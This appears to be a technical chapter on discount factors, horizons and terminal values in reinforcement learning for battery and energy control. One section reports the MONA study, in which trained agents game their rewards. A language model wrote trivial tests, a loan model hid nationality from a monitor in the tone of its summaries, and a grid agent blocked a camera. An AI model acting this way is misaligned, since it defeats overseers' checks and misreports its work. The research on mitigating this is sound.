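### Totals, averages and unequal steps

If every episode lasts T steps, the undiscounted sum is T times the average reward per step, so the same policies maximise both. This no longer holds when episode length varies. The delivery robot averages 0.35 per step if it delivers promptly and 0.15 if it circles first, so the average favours prompt delivery, but the sum favours circling because the episode is longer.

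An undiscounted sum gives every step the same weight, so it weights all hours equally only if the steps are equally long. Suppose a simulation uses 15-minute steps by day and hourly steps at night, and subtracts 1 for each step in which a room is too cold. A cold hour then adds a penalty of 4 by day and 1 at night. To weight all hours equally, the designer should multiply the penalty by the step's length. An electricity cost calculated from energy in kilowatt-hours already accounts for step length. If the simulator reports power, the designer has to multiply it by the step length, as Jones and Peet do.

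### Demand charges

Jones and Peet call an objective additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend only on the time and on the state and action at that time. A discounted sum also has this form, because discounting only multiplies each term by a number fixed in advance. A discounted sum therefore cannot represent an objective that lacks this form, whatever the value of γ, unless the designer changes the reward or the state.

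Demand charges are the most important example in energy management. Customers pay for their highest power draw in a billing period as well as the energy they use. *Combined Peak Reduction and Self-Consumption Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) explains that the regulator in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, adopted such a charge for homes because the cost of a distribution grid depends mainly on its capacity. In *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?*, Ruddick, Coosemans and colleagues (2026) use a contract from January 2023 that costs €3.66 per kilowatt each month, based on the month's highest 15-minute average power, with a minimum of 2.5 kW.

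Suppose a house draws a steady 1 kW and an electric car needs 7.4 kWh overnight. The energy price is constant, so the energy costs the same however the car is charged. Charging for two hours at 3.7 kW raises the house's draw to 4.7 kW, for a demand charge of €17.20. Charging for five hours at 1.48 kW keeps the draw at 2.48 kW, just below the billed minimum, for a demand charge of €9.15.

No value of the discount factor γ on the energy bill makes the controller choose slow charging. With γ = 1, all schedules cost the same. With γ below 1, later purchases count for less, so the controller charges at full power in the last two hours before departure, and the peak is again 4.7 kW.

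A discount cannot work because the cost of a high draw depends on the rest of the month. If the house has stayed below 2.5 kW so far, a quarter of an hour at 4.7 kW adds €8.05 to the bill. If it has already reached 5 kW, the same quarter of an hour adds nothing. The weight γ^t depends only on the time, so it is the same in both cases.

The controller can distinguish them if its state includes the highest draw so far. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Scheduling of DER under Demand Charges*, use this method for buildings with solar panels, batteries and flexible loads. If z is the draw in the current step, c the highest draw so far and d the price per kilowatt, the reward for the step includes

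$$-\,d\,\max(z_t - c_t,\, 0), \qquad c_{t+1} = \max(c_t,\, z_t).$$

The controller thus incurs a cost only when it sets a new peak, and these costs add up to the full charge. The table shows four readings from one month, with c starting at the 2.5 kW minimum, which costs €9.15 in any case.

| Draw | Highest draw before | Increase | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 kW | 2.5 kW | 0.5 kW | €1.83 |
| 4.7 kW | 3.0 kW | 1.7 kW | €6.22 |
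| 4.0 kW | 4.7 kW | 0 | €0 |
| 5.2 kW | 4.7 kW | 0.5 kW | €1.83 |

With the minimum, the payments come to €19.03, which is 5.2 × €3.66.

The payments add up correctly only without a discount. Suppose the controller's forecast includes an unavoidable load that will raise the peak by 1 kW in three weeks. Raising the peak by that amount today costs nothing extra. But with γ = 0.999 and 15-minute steps, the later payment counts for only 13% of its value, so raising the peak today appears to cost an extra €3.17. The controller will therefore avoid useful charging that would not increase the total payment.

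Jones and Peet proved with a small example that dynamic programming can fail without the extra state. A store can be empty or full. Filling it earns 1 in the first step, emptying it earns 1 in the second, and filling it again earns 0.5 in the third. A single penalty applies to the highest level reached, and it is 1 if the store is ever full. The best plan is to fill, empty and fill again, for a total of 1.5. If the controller recalculates at the third step without a record that the store was full before, it weighs the penalty of 1 against the reward of 0.5 and leaves the store empty.

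Some tariffs require the controller to track more than one peak. *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025) adds two states because its tariff charges separately for the month's highest draw and the highest draw between 16:00 and 21:00. *Home Battery Dispatch under a Tiered Peak Power Tariff* (2023) considers a charge on the average of a month's N largest daily peaks, so the controller has to track several of them.

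The Flemish tariff charges for the mean of the last twelve monthly peaks, so adding a kilowatt to one month's peak raises twelve monthly bills, each by a twelfth of the monthly rate. The full cost of that kilowatt therefore equals one month's rate, which a 2025 tariff sheet from the Vlaamse Nutsregulator, the Flemish utility regulator, lists as €4.09 per kilowatt per month. The controller needs to track only the current month's peak.

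A controller may also plan over a much shorter period than the tariff covers. In *Economic MPC with an Online Reference Trajectory for Battery Scheduling* (2024), the plan covers 24 to 48 hours and the tariff covers a month. *Deferrable Load Scheduling under Demand Charge* (2020) reports that applying the whole demand charge to each short plan makes the controller so cautious that it gives up most of its other benefits. Dividing the charge equally among the steps works only slightly better. The paper's own method adds a cost only if the plan exceeds the highest draw so far.

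### Learning from a single peak

A correct objective can still be hard to learn. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a controller for a chilled-water tank under a tariff with a demand charge. The controller reduced the weekly cost by 7.8%, more than either of two simple rules, mainly by cooling the tank at midday when electricity was cheap. But its peak demand was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of a plant without a tank, while one of the rules kept the peak to 209 kW. Zhao and colleagues explain that a single hour of the week determines the charge, and that the controller did not learn within 100,000 training steps how its earlier decisions affected that hour.

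Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, found a more extreme failure. Their controller could switch off air conditioning at most three times in a 96-step day to keep a company's load below a limit. It received 1 or −1 at the last step, depending on whether it had succeeded all day. After a million training steps, it succeeded on none of 100 test days. When they allowed it to switch off the air conditioning only if the forecast load was high, it succeeded on all of them with perfect forecasts, and on 17% to 74% with noisy ones. (These figures are for a threshold of 1.0, against a load limit of 1.24.)

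### Smoothness and the spread of outcomes

Smoothness also depends on more than one step. At a constant price, charging at 4, 4, 0 and 0 kW in successive steps costs the same as charging at 4, 0, 4 and 0 kW, although the second schedule switches the charger on twice. A designer who wants to avoid switching can add a penalty of one cent for every kilowatt of change between steps. If the charger is off before and after, the penalty adds 8 cents to the first schedule and 16 to the second. The state then has to include the previous power level, because the penalty depends on it.

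The expected sum also ignores how widely results vary. A controller with a monthly bill of €100 scores the same as one whose bill is €60 or €140 with equal probability. If both bills are due at the end of the month, a discount reduces both scores by the same factor and leaves them equal. A designer who dislikes large bills could add a penalty of €1 for every euro above €120. The second controller's expected cost then rises to €110, while the first stays at €100. To account for this penalty during the month, the controller needs the bill so far as an input, because another €10 takes the bill past €120 if it is already €115, but not if it is €50.

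*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises this approach by adding the necessary information about past rewards to the state, which turns an objective that is not a sum of rewards into one that is. In the worst case the controller has to store every past reward, but a few numbers were enough for all the objectives studied in the paper.

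The added information must also be available after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses this requirement for controllers whose state includes the rewards collected so far. A household controller can read its peak from the meter. If the reward exists only in the simulator, the controller needs a substitute, such as a learned model that estimates the reward.

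## Deciding whether the task itself calls for a discount

A discount belongs in the objective only if the reason for it would still hold with an exact model and a perfect optimiser. Unstable learning and distrust of distant forecasts do not qualify, because they are problems with the method. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give two reasons that come from the task itself: rewards may lose value over time, as money does, and the task may end at random.

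### Interest on money

If money earns interest at a yearly rate i, a payment of €1 due in a year costs only 1/(1+i) euros today. With n steps in a year, the discount factor for one step is

$$\gamma = (1+i)^{-1/n}.$$

| Step length | γ at 5% a year |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.9999986 |
| 1 hour | 0.999994 |
| 1 day | 0.99987 |
| 1 year | 0.952 |

With 15-minute steps, the effective horizon is about 20 years. Interest reduces the value of a €10 saving at the end of a day by roughly a tenth of a cent. A discount factor of 0.99 per step would require interest of 162% a day, and even 0.999 would require 10% a day.

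Interest hardly discourages storage either. By the storage rule given earlier, energy bought at the Portuguese night price and used at the peak would still pay for itself after 14 years, if the battery could hold it that long. Even the gain of a fortieth of a cent at the standard price would exceed the interest for almost three weeks. If the customer pays one bill at the end of the month, all the month's purchases are paid for on the same day, so the correct discount factor within the month is exactly 1.

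Interest matters when a decision covers years. Suppose a battery costs €10,000 and saves €1,000 at the end of each year for 12 years. Without discounting, the gain is €2,000. At 5% interest, the savings are worth only €8,863 today, so the purchase loses €1,137. It pays off only if the interest rate is below about 2.9%.

The same applies to battery lifetime. Suppose hard use brings a €10,000 replacement forward from year 12 to year 10, and the site closes in year 15, when any battery is worthless. The plain sum includes one replacement either way, so hard use appears to cost nothing. At a 5% discount rate, a replacement in year 10 costs €6,139 in today's money, and one in year 12 costs €5,568. Hard use therefore has to earn an extra €571 in today's money, or about €74 a year for ten years. The designer can calculate this once and give it to the daily controller as a wear cost per kilowatt-hour,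 so the controller can keep γ = 1.

### A random ending

Suppose a task continues after each step with probability q, whatever the controller does, and nothing is gained or lost after it ends. The controller collects the reward at step k only if the task has survived k times, which has probability q^k. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + q\,r_1 + q^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\big],$$

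which is the discounted return with γ = q. The ground for this discount is a measurable quantity, the chance of surviving each step.

For most equipment, the chance of surviving a time step is very close to 1. An inverter that fails on average once in five years survives a 15-minute step with probability 0.999994. A discount factor of 0.99 would fit an inverter that fails about once every 25 hours. But a car at a public charging point might have a 5% chance of leaving in each 15-minute step. A controller that postpones charging to a cheaper hour may find the car gone, and γ = 0.95 accounts for this risk correctly.

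Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. For example, if hard use makes a battery more likely to fail, the designer should model failure as an event with its own probability and cost, and leave γ at 1. γ should also stay at 1 if the simulator already ends episodes at random, because discounting would count that risk twice.

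The chance of ending may also change with time. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, derived the right weights for any distribution of lengths that the controller cannot influence. The controller collects the reward at step h only if the episode length H is at least h, so the weight of that step is

$$\gamma(h) = P(H \ge h).$$

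These weights need not shrink by the same factor at every step. Suppose a car always stays at least four hours and then leaves after 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 hours with equal probability. The average stay is six hours. A constant hourly γ of 0.833 gives the same average but quite different weights:

| Hour | Chance that the car is still there | Weight with γ = 0.833 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
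| 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.23 |

In the backward recursion, the factor between hours h and h + 1 is γ(h+1)/γ(h), the chance that a car still present will stay another hour. It is 1 until the fourth hour and then falls to 0.8, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. The best action therefore depends on how long the car has been there, so the controller's state must include that time.

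Mandal and colleagues tested a learner that uses these weights on Taxi, a small grid where a driver picks up a passenger and takes them to one of four places. In one test, episode lengths followed the constant-risk pattern with γ = 0.95. Over 100 episodes, their learner lost less reward than versions of an existing algorithm that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 (the correct average) or 30 steps. With some other distributions of episode length, it only matched the best fixed-length version.

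For a task of known length T, the formula gives every step up to T a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. The task's ending is not random, so it gives no reason to discount the steps before it.

### Finishing sooner

Taxi's rewards also encourage speed without a discount. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a delivery gives a reward of 20, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off carries a penalty of 10. A designer who wants a task finished quickly can use a per-step penalty, a discount or a deadline, but these can rank the same policies differently. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and has two routes. One always takes 20 steps, and the other takes 4 or 36 with equal probability.

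| Rule | Always 20 steps | 4 or 36 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Cost of 0.01 per step | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deadline of 24 steps | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The discount favours the unpredictable route because arriving 16 steps early raises the discounted value more than arriving 16 steps late lowers it. Under a fixed penalty per step, only the average arrival time matters, and under a deadline, only the chance of arriving before it matters.

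The rules also differ when an attempt can fail. Suppose an attempt takes 20 steps and succeeds 10% of the time, and the robot can decline to start. With the discount, the attempt is worth 0.036, so the robot tries. With the cost per step, it is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the robot declines. Declining is correct if the steps use up something valuable, such as the robot's working time.

A designer who knows what an hour of delay costs should subtract that cost from the reward. If the result is useless after a certain time, as with a bus that has to leave the depot at 06:00, a deadline describes the task accurately. A discount fits a result that loses a fixed percentage of its value per step, but it also shrinks every other reward, including electricity costs that have nothing to do with speed.

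For γ very close to 1, the discount behaves much like a small cost per step. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* gives an approximation for tasks with a single reward of 1 for success. With p for the probability of success and L for the average number of steps in successful attempts, the discounted return is about

$$p\,\big[\,1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\,\big].$$

Each step thus lowers the return by about 1 − γ, but only if the attempt succeeds. For attempts of up to H steps, the error in this approximation is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². With H = 96, this bound is 0.004 at γ = 0.999 and 0.45 at γ = 0.99, so it guarantees little at 0.99.

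### Shorter reasoning in language models

The same paper tests a discount whose purpose really is speed. Language models that reason before answering produce long text, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. The experiments trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of γ^K for a correct answer, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and 0 for a wrong one. The discount did not apply to the tokens of the final answer or to a separate reward for correct formatting. When it applied to the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

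The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same question. Since discounted models write less, they also see less text in training, so the experiments gave them extra attempts where necessary. For each model, the paper reports the discount that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy on the training problems. Some of the results on separate test problems were:

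| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Across all twelve comparisons, answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only between one and two more correct answers, because that competition has 30 problems.

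All runs also had a deadline, set as a maximum answer length. For GSM8K the maximum was 786 tokens, while the undiscounted answers in the table averaged 218 or fewer. A limit so far above the usual length does little to encourage short answers.

The choice of γ still matters. If all answers had the average length, then at γ = 0.999 the reduction from 218 to 170 tokens would raise the score of a correct answer by about 5%. Accuracy could then fall from 91% to 87% with the average score about unchanged. In another experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ continued to shorten the answers but could reduce accuracy. A designer who wants shorter answers only if accuracy does not fall has to check accuracy separately, as this paper did.

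### Endless tasks and the average-reward dispute

In a task that never ends, a discount keeps the sum of rewards finite. This mathematical convenience doesn't by itself show that the designer cares less about later rewards. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting may not define a best policy in such a task.

The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists if the controller can choose its action separately in each state. But practical controllers use function approximation, meaning that a limited set of parameters determines the actions in all states, and the optimal policy may be outside their reach. Among the policies within reach, one may be better in some states and worse in others. Suppose that a battery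 rule has two possible settings, with these discounted values:

| Setting | Value from a full battery | Value from an empty battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

Neither setting is better in both states, so the definition does not say which one to choose.

Defenders of discounting can reply that the designer only has to fix a distribution of starting states and maximise the average value over it. If half the runs start with a full battery, A scores 6.5 and B scores 6, but if only a fifth do, A scores 4.4 and B is better. Each distribution then gives a definite best choice, though that choice depends on the distribution.

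Naik and colleagues consider this reply and reject it for endless tasks. They argue that it gives too much importance to the start of the controller's life, and that the controller may never return to its starting states. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends in it. If the starting state comes from that distribution, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward at every step equals the long-run average r̄. The weighted discounted value is therefore

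$$\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \cdots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount now multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the designer might as well maximise the average reward directly.

An ordinary discounted algorithm can still fail to maximise the average reward if its γ is too low. In an example from the same paper, a controller repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both choices take five steps in total, the second earns twice as much on average, but a low γ favours the first.

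The objection does not hold when episodes restart. Naik and colleagues accept the sum of rewards as the natural objective for episodes. The language-model experiments, for example, draw each question from a fixed distribution, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in this setting, a limited, finite set of policies contains one that is best for every γ close enough to 1. The same reasoning applies to a battery task made of separate days with a known mix of starting conditions. For a controller that runs for years without a reset, the defenders' reply does produce an objective, but it is a strange one because it depends mostly on rewards from the first few days.

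Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, repeat the case against discounting in endless tasks. They also explain that learning algorithms for the average reward typically need every state to be reachable from every other under some policy. A battery's charge level meets this condition because the controller can always charge or discharge, but its wear does not, since no action restores lost capacity unless the model includes replacement. Kazemi and colleagues extend their method to somewhat weaker conditions, in which the controller may leave some states for good.

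The average reward is also no use for a task that ends. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if the model represents the ending as a final state that gives zero reward forever, every policy has a long-run average reward of zero.

### What preference axioms can settle

Economists and computer scientists have also tried to derive discounting from axioms about consistent preferences. Tjalling Koopmans published the first such derivation in 1960, for endless streams of consumption without uncertainty. In the additive form of his theory, periods in which two streams are identical do not affect their ranking, so streams are ranked by a weighted sum over periods. He also assumed stationarity, which means that adding the same first period to both streams does not change their ranking. Each weight must then be a constant multiple γ of the previous one. Because the streams never end and preferences must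 be continuous, γ must be below 1.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this approach to controllers that act under uncertainty. He starts from preferences between prospects, each consisting of a state and the policy that the agent will follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are the standard conditions for ranking gambles by their expected value. The others are that:

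- the agent does not care about differences between policies in situations that can never arise;
- its ranking of plans does not change between the moment before it takes an action and the moment after;
- what happens extremely far in the future makes almost no difference.

From the first six, Pitis derived a recursion for the value U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s',\Pi)\,\big].$$

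The discount Γ can differ between states and actions and can exceed 1 in places. The seventh axiom requires only that the weight on consequences shrinks to zero as they become more distant. Pitis also proved that a fixed γ below 1 in an endless task and γ = 1 in an episodic task both satisfy all seven axioms. His axioms therefore do not favour a discount for a one-day battery schedule.

He also proved that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the truly best policy optimal. The choice of γ still matters, because a designer would need to know the value of every action under the best policy to construct that reward function, and the function could still rank the other policies wrongly.

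*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) offers an axiom that a designer can use as a test. In the test, a fair coin decides which of two battery runs happens, one that saves €10 or one that saves €2, and the designer must add an idle 15-minute step before one of them. If the designer does not care which run is delayed, then γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the average discounted saving is €5.95 if the better run is delayed and €5.99 if the worse one is. This four-cent difference would not appear on the electricity bill, so a designer who wants a low bill should not care which run is delayed.

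Bowling and colleagues proved that this axiom, together with the standard four, is equivalent to maximising a sum of rewards with a discount that may depend on the step just taken. The preferences determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it for convenience.

The assumptions only partly fit an engineered controller. Its designer can state preferences as consistently as the axioms require, and can often take them directly from a bill. But a fixed end date conflicts with stationarity, because adding a step at the start pushes another step past the end. With a demand charge, the reward also depends on more than the current step unless the state includes the highest draw so far.

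### Cutting the horizon on purpose

A designer may also want a controller to ignore the future because the reward is imperfect. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that increases the reward only by enabling a later one. A controller with γ = 0 optimises only the immediate reward, so it has no incentive to prepare such a hack.

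Such a controller would also never charge a battery for later use. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines one-step optimisation with an approval reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how useful each action will be later and adds that judgement to the immediate reward. The controller can learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

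"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these easily but did badly on better, held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-out tests.

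In the second task, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by this change and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

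The third task was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1, and each step cost 0.01. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. An undiscounted sum favours this trick as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With one-step optimisation and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. With inaccurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the trick.

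Under this method, the agent gives up reward by design, and it will not learn a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. Someone must also provide approval at every step. The agent can still use hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test outputs. The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass on nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

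A horizon of several steps can keep nearby rewards at full weight and exclude all later ones, whereas a discount with γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards gradually and never quite removes them. The exclusion is imperfect when the horizon is longer than one step, because the excluded rewards still influence the controller's later choices, and those choices affect the rewards inside the horizon.

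A metered electricity bill gives little reason for such a restriction, unless the controller can tamper with the meter.

### A decision list for a task of fixed length

Start with γ = 1 and change the objective only for a reason in this list:

1. If payments fall due over several years, calculate γ from the interest rate and the step length. For a schedule of a day or a month, leave it at 1.
2. If the task may stop early for reasons outside the controller's influence, weight each step by the chance of reaching it. Leave out this weight if the simulator already produces the early endings.
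3. If delay is costly, subtract its cost per step, or set a deadline if a late result is useless. Use a discount if the result loses a fixed percentage of its value per step.
4. If the system keeps running after the last step, give a value to the state it ends in, such as the energy left in a battery. A discount does not supply this value.
5. If the controller could exploit the reward through a plan of several steps, correct the reward. If that is impossible, consider a short horizon with approval for each step.

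If both interest and a random ending apply, the discount factor is the product of their individual factors. For a battery with 5% yearly interest and an inverter that fails once in five years, the product is about 0.999993 per 15-minute step. Over a single day, this reduces the weight of the last step by less than 0.1%.

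## Choosing the horizon and valuing what is left at its end

A controller that maximises an undiscounted sum over one day empties the battery before midnight, even at a poor price, because leftover energy adds nothing to that sum. Starting the next day with whatever charge remains does not prevent this, because the battery is already empty. *Dynamic Energy Management* (Moehle, Busseti and colleagues, 2019) describes the same behaviour in planners for power networks, where storage ends the horizon empty unless the designer sets a condition or a cost for its final level.

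Suppose the Portuguese battery holds 100 kWh at 23:00 after a sunny day, and the building draws a steady 20 kW. After the 5% discharge loss, 95 kWh are usable. The controller feeds 20 kWh to the building, which saves €1.80 at the night price, and exports the other 75 kWh for €4.13. It gains €5.93 in total, whereas the same energy would have saved €19.00 in the next day's peak hours.

The true loss is smaller than the difference between these two figures, because the battery can refill after midnight. Storing 100 kWh again requires buying about 105 kWh at €0.09 per kWh, which costs €9.47. Emptying the battery before midnight therefore costs €3.55.

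The loss depends on the hour at which the horizon ends. If the planning day ended at 10:00, just before the morning peak, the controller would have no cheap hours left for refilling the battery. If the battery held 100 kWh at 09:00, the controller would gain €6.13 by emptying it. The building would then pay €12.00 for electricity in the morning peak and €3.88 in the afternoon to replace the rest of the energy for the evening peak, a net loss of €9.75. Ending the day at 22:00 does the least harm on this tariff. Electricity is cheaper after 22:00 than before, so purchased energy is not worth carrying past that hour, and the only possible loss is from surplus solar energy.

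### Pricing the energy that remains

The designer can correct the objective by adding a terminal value:

$$r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{T-1} + v\, s_T.$$

Here s_T is the energy in the battery at the end of the horizon, and v is its value per kilowatt-hour, which should equal how much one more stored kilowatt-hour would lower later bills. At midnight, a stored kilowatt-hour saves the controller from buying 1/0.95 kWh at €0.09 later in the night, so v is 9.5 cents. The peak price of 20 cents does not determine v, because the controller can fill the battery more cheaply before the peak begins.

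An estimate of v does not have to be exact. For the battery with 100 kWh at 23:00, the controller's behaviour changes at only three values:

| Value per stored kWh | Behaviour until midnight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.2 cents | Feeds the building and exports the rest | €3.55 |
| 5.2 to 8.6 cents | Feeds the building but exports nothing | €0.19 |
| 8.6 to 9.5 cents | Holds the energy | None |
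| Above 9.5 cents | Fills the battery | None |

Filling the battery early costs nothing here because the price stays the same until 08:00. But setting v too high loses money if the horizon ends just before a cheap period. Suppose the horizon ends at 22:00 and the designer sets v to the peak price of 20 cents, forgetting the discharge loss. Using a stored kilowatt-hour in the evening peak saves only 19 cents, so the controller keeps the energy in the battery. The building then buys 80 kWh at the peak price, which costs about €8 more than using the stored energy and refilling the battery after 22:00.

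A single number is also too crude if the value of energy depends on how much the battery already holds. At 10:00, the first 63 kWh are worth 19 cents each because they cover the morning peak. The next 84 kWh are worth 10.5 cents each because they replace energy that the controller would otherwise buy in the afternoon for the evening. Each further kilowatt-hour is worth 9.5 cents.

Hydropower planners face the same problem over much longer periods, and they call their terminal values water values. A water value is the extra future revenue a reservoir can earn from one more unit of stored water. *Medium-term optimization of pumped hydro storage with stochastic intrastage subproblems* (2014) describes the method for Switzerland, where large seasonal reservoirs typically connect to smaller ones with a daily cycle. Planning every hour of a year would take too much computation, so the planner works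 in weekly steps and estimates the future revenue, or profit-to-go, for different reservoir levels. These estimates give a water value for each week and level, which is the opportunity cost of releasing water now.

In a chain of reservoirs, the value of the remaining water also depends on which reservoir holds it. *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (2024) models the most electricity that a given amount of carried-over water could generate later, and uses this model to derive a separate marginal value for each reservoir. It tests the method on Portland General Electric's system in Oregon.

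A battery operator without a seasonal plan can calculate terminal values by repetition. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) starts with a terminal value of zero, calculates the value of each state at the first step, and uses the results as terminal values for the next round. On the Portuguese tariff, one round is enough. Even in a one-day plan with no terminal value, a kilowatt-hour in storage at the first midnight is worth 9.5 cents, because the plan includes the peaks that follow.

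The paper recommends stopping the iteration when the policy no longer changes, even if the values still do. Without a discount, each round adds another day's result to every value, so the values may never settle. The differences in value between battery levels can settle, and only these differences affect decisions. In an informal trial, the procedure kept the controller from emptying the battery at the end of the horizon.

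### Fixing the final level

A simpler remedy is to require a particular final level. Moehle and colleagues mention two common choices, half full and equal to the current level. The requirement prevents depletion but rules out every other final level, however much it would earn.

Suppose the Portuguese battery must hold 150 kWh at 22:00. Even if it is full at 18:00, it can release only 50 kWh during the evening peak, of which 47.5 kWh reaches the building. The building buys the remaining 32.5 kWh it needs at the peak price and pays about €3.26 more than the same energy would have cost from storage.

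*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) shows how closely the two remedies, constraining the final state and assigning it a value, correspond. Its daily schedule can include a hard target for the water left in each reservoir at the end of the day. Alternatively, the planner can drop the target and add the value of the remaining water to the objective, which lets the schedule use more water on a day with unusually high prices.

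Electricity markets have this problem too. *On the Efficiency of Energy Markets with Non-Merchant Storage* (2022) studies a day-ahead market that schedules storage for 24 hours at a time and may fix how much energy is stored at the end. The paper notes that a rolling horizon or an estimated value for stored energy could replace the fixed level, but that both raise similar end-of-horizon problems.

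A fixed level can also distort investment decisions. *Effect of modeled time horizon on quantifying the need for long-duration storage* criticises models that planners use to decide which power plants and storage to build. These models usually balance storage within each day, so they leave out the benefit of moving energy from one day to another.

### Terminal rewards and learned values

A learning controller can receive the terminal value as a reward at the last step. Zhang, Sun and Mustafa (2024), in *Proactive Load-Shaping Strategies with Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Residential Households*, trained a controller that charges and discharges a home battery to hide which appliances are running. They criticise earlier work for ignoring the battery level at the end of each cycle. Each of their episodes lasts one day, divided into 1,440 one-minute steps, and the last step gives a reward of 10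 for a full battery and proportionally less for a partly full one. Because the battery starts full, this reward encourages the controller to return it to its starting level.

Zhang and colleagues set this reward by hand, so it does not represent the price of replacing the energy. Discounting by γ = 0.99 per minute would also reduce it to less than a millionth of its full value when viewed from the start of the day.

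A learned value function, or critic, can supply the terminal value when prices, weather and demand are too complicated for a direct calculation. The controller plans a few steps with a model and adds the critic's estimate of the return from the state it reaches. Errors in that estimate, including any caused by the training discount, affect the plan. On the Portuguese tariff, a critic trained with γ = 0.99 would value the last of 100 kWh stored at midnight at about 7 cents instead of 9.5, because it discounts the later savings. The controller would then feed the building from the battery before midnight and lose the 19 cents shown in the table.

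### Planning further than the decisions

Another remedy is model predictive control, whose planning horizon can extend past the decisions the controller carries out. For example, the controller can plan two days and carry out only the first, which is called the decision horizon. The plan still leaves the battery empty at the end of the second day, but the controller replans before that day begins.

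How much further the plan must extend depends on the storage and on the prices. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, developed an exact test for storage with known prices. They call a planning horizon a forecast horizon if no price after its end can change what the controller should do within the decision horizon. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the lowest and the highest storage levels that the controller can reach by the end of the planning horizon.
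2. Find the most profitable plan that ends at the lowest level.
3. Find the most profitable plan that ends at the highest level.
4. Compare the storage levels of the two plans at the end of the decision horizon. If they are equal, the planning horizon is long enough.

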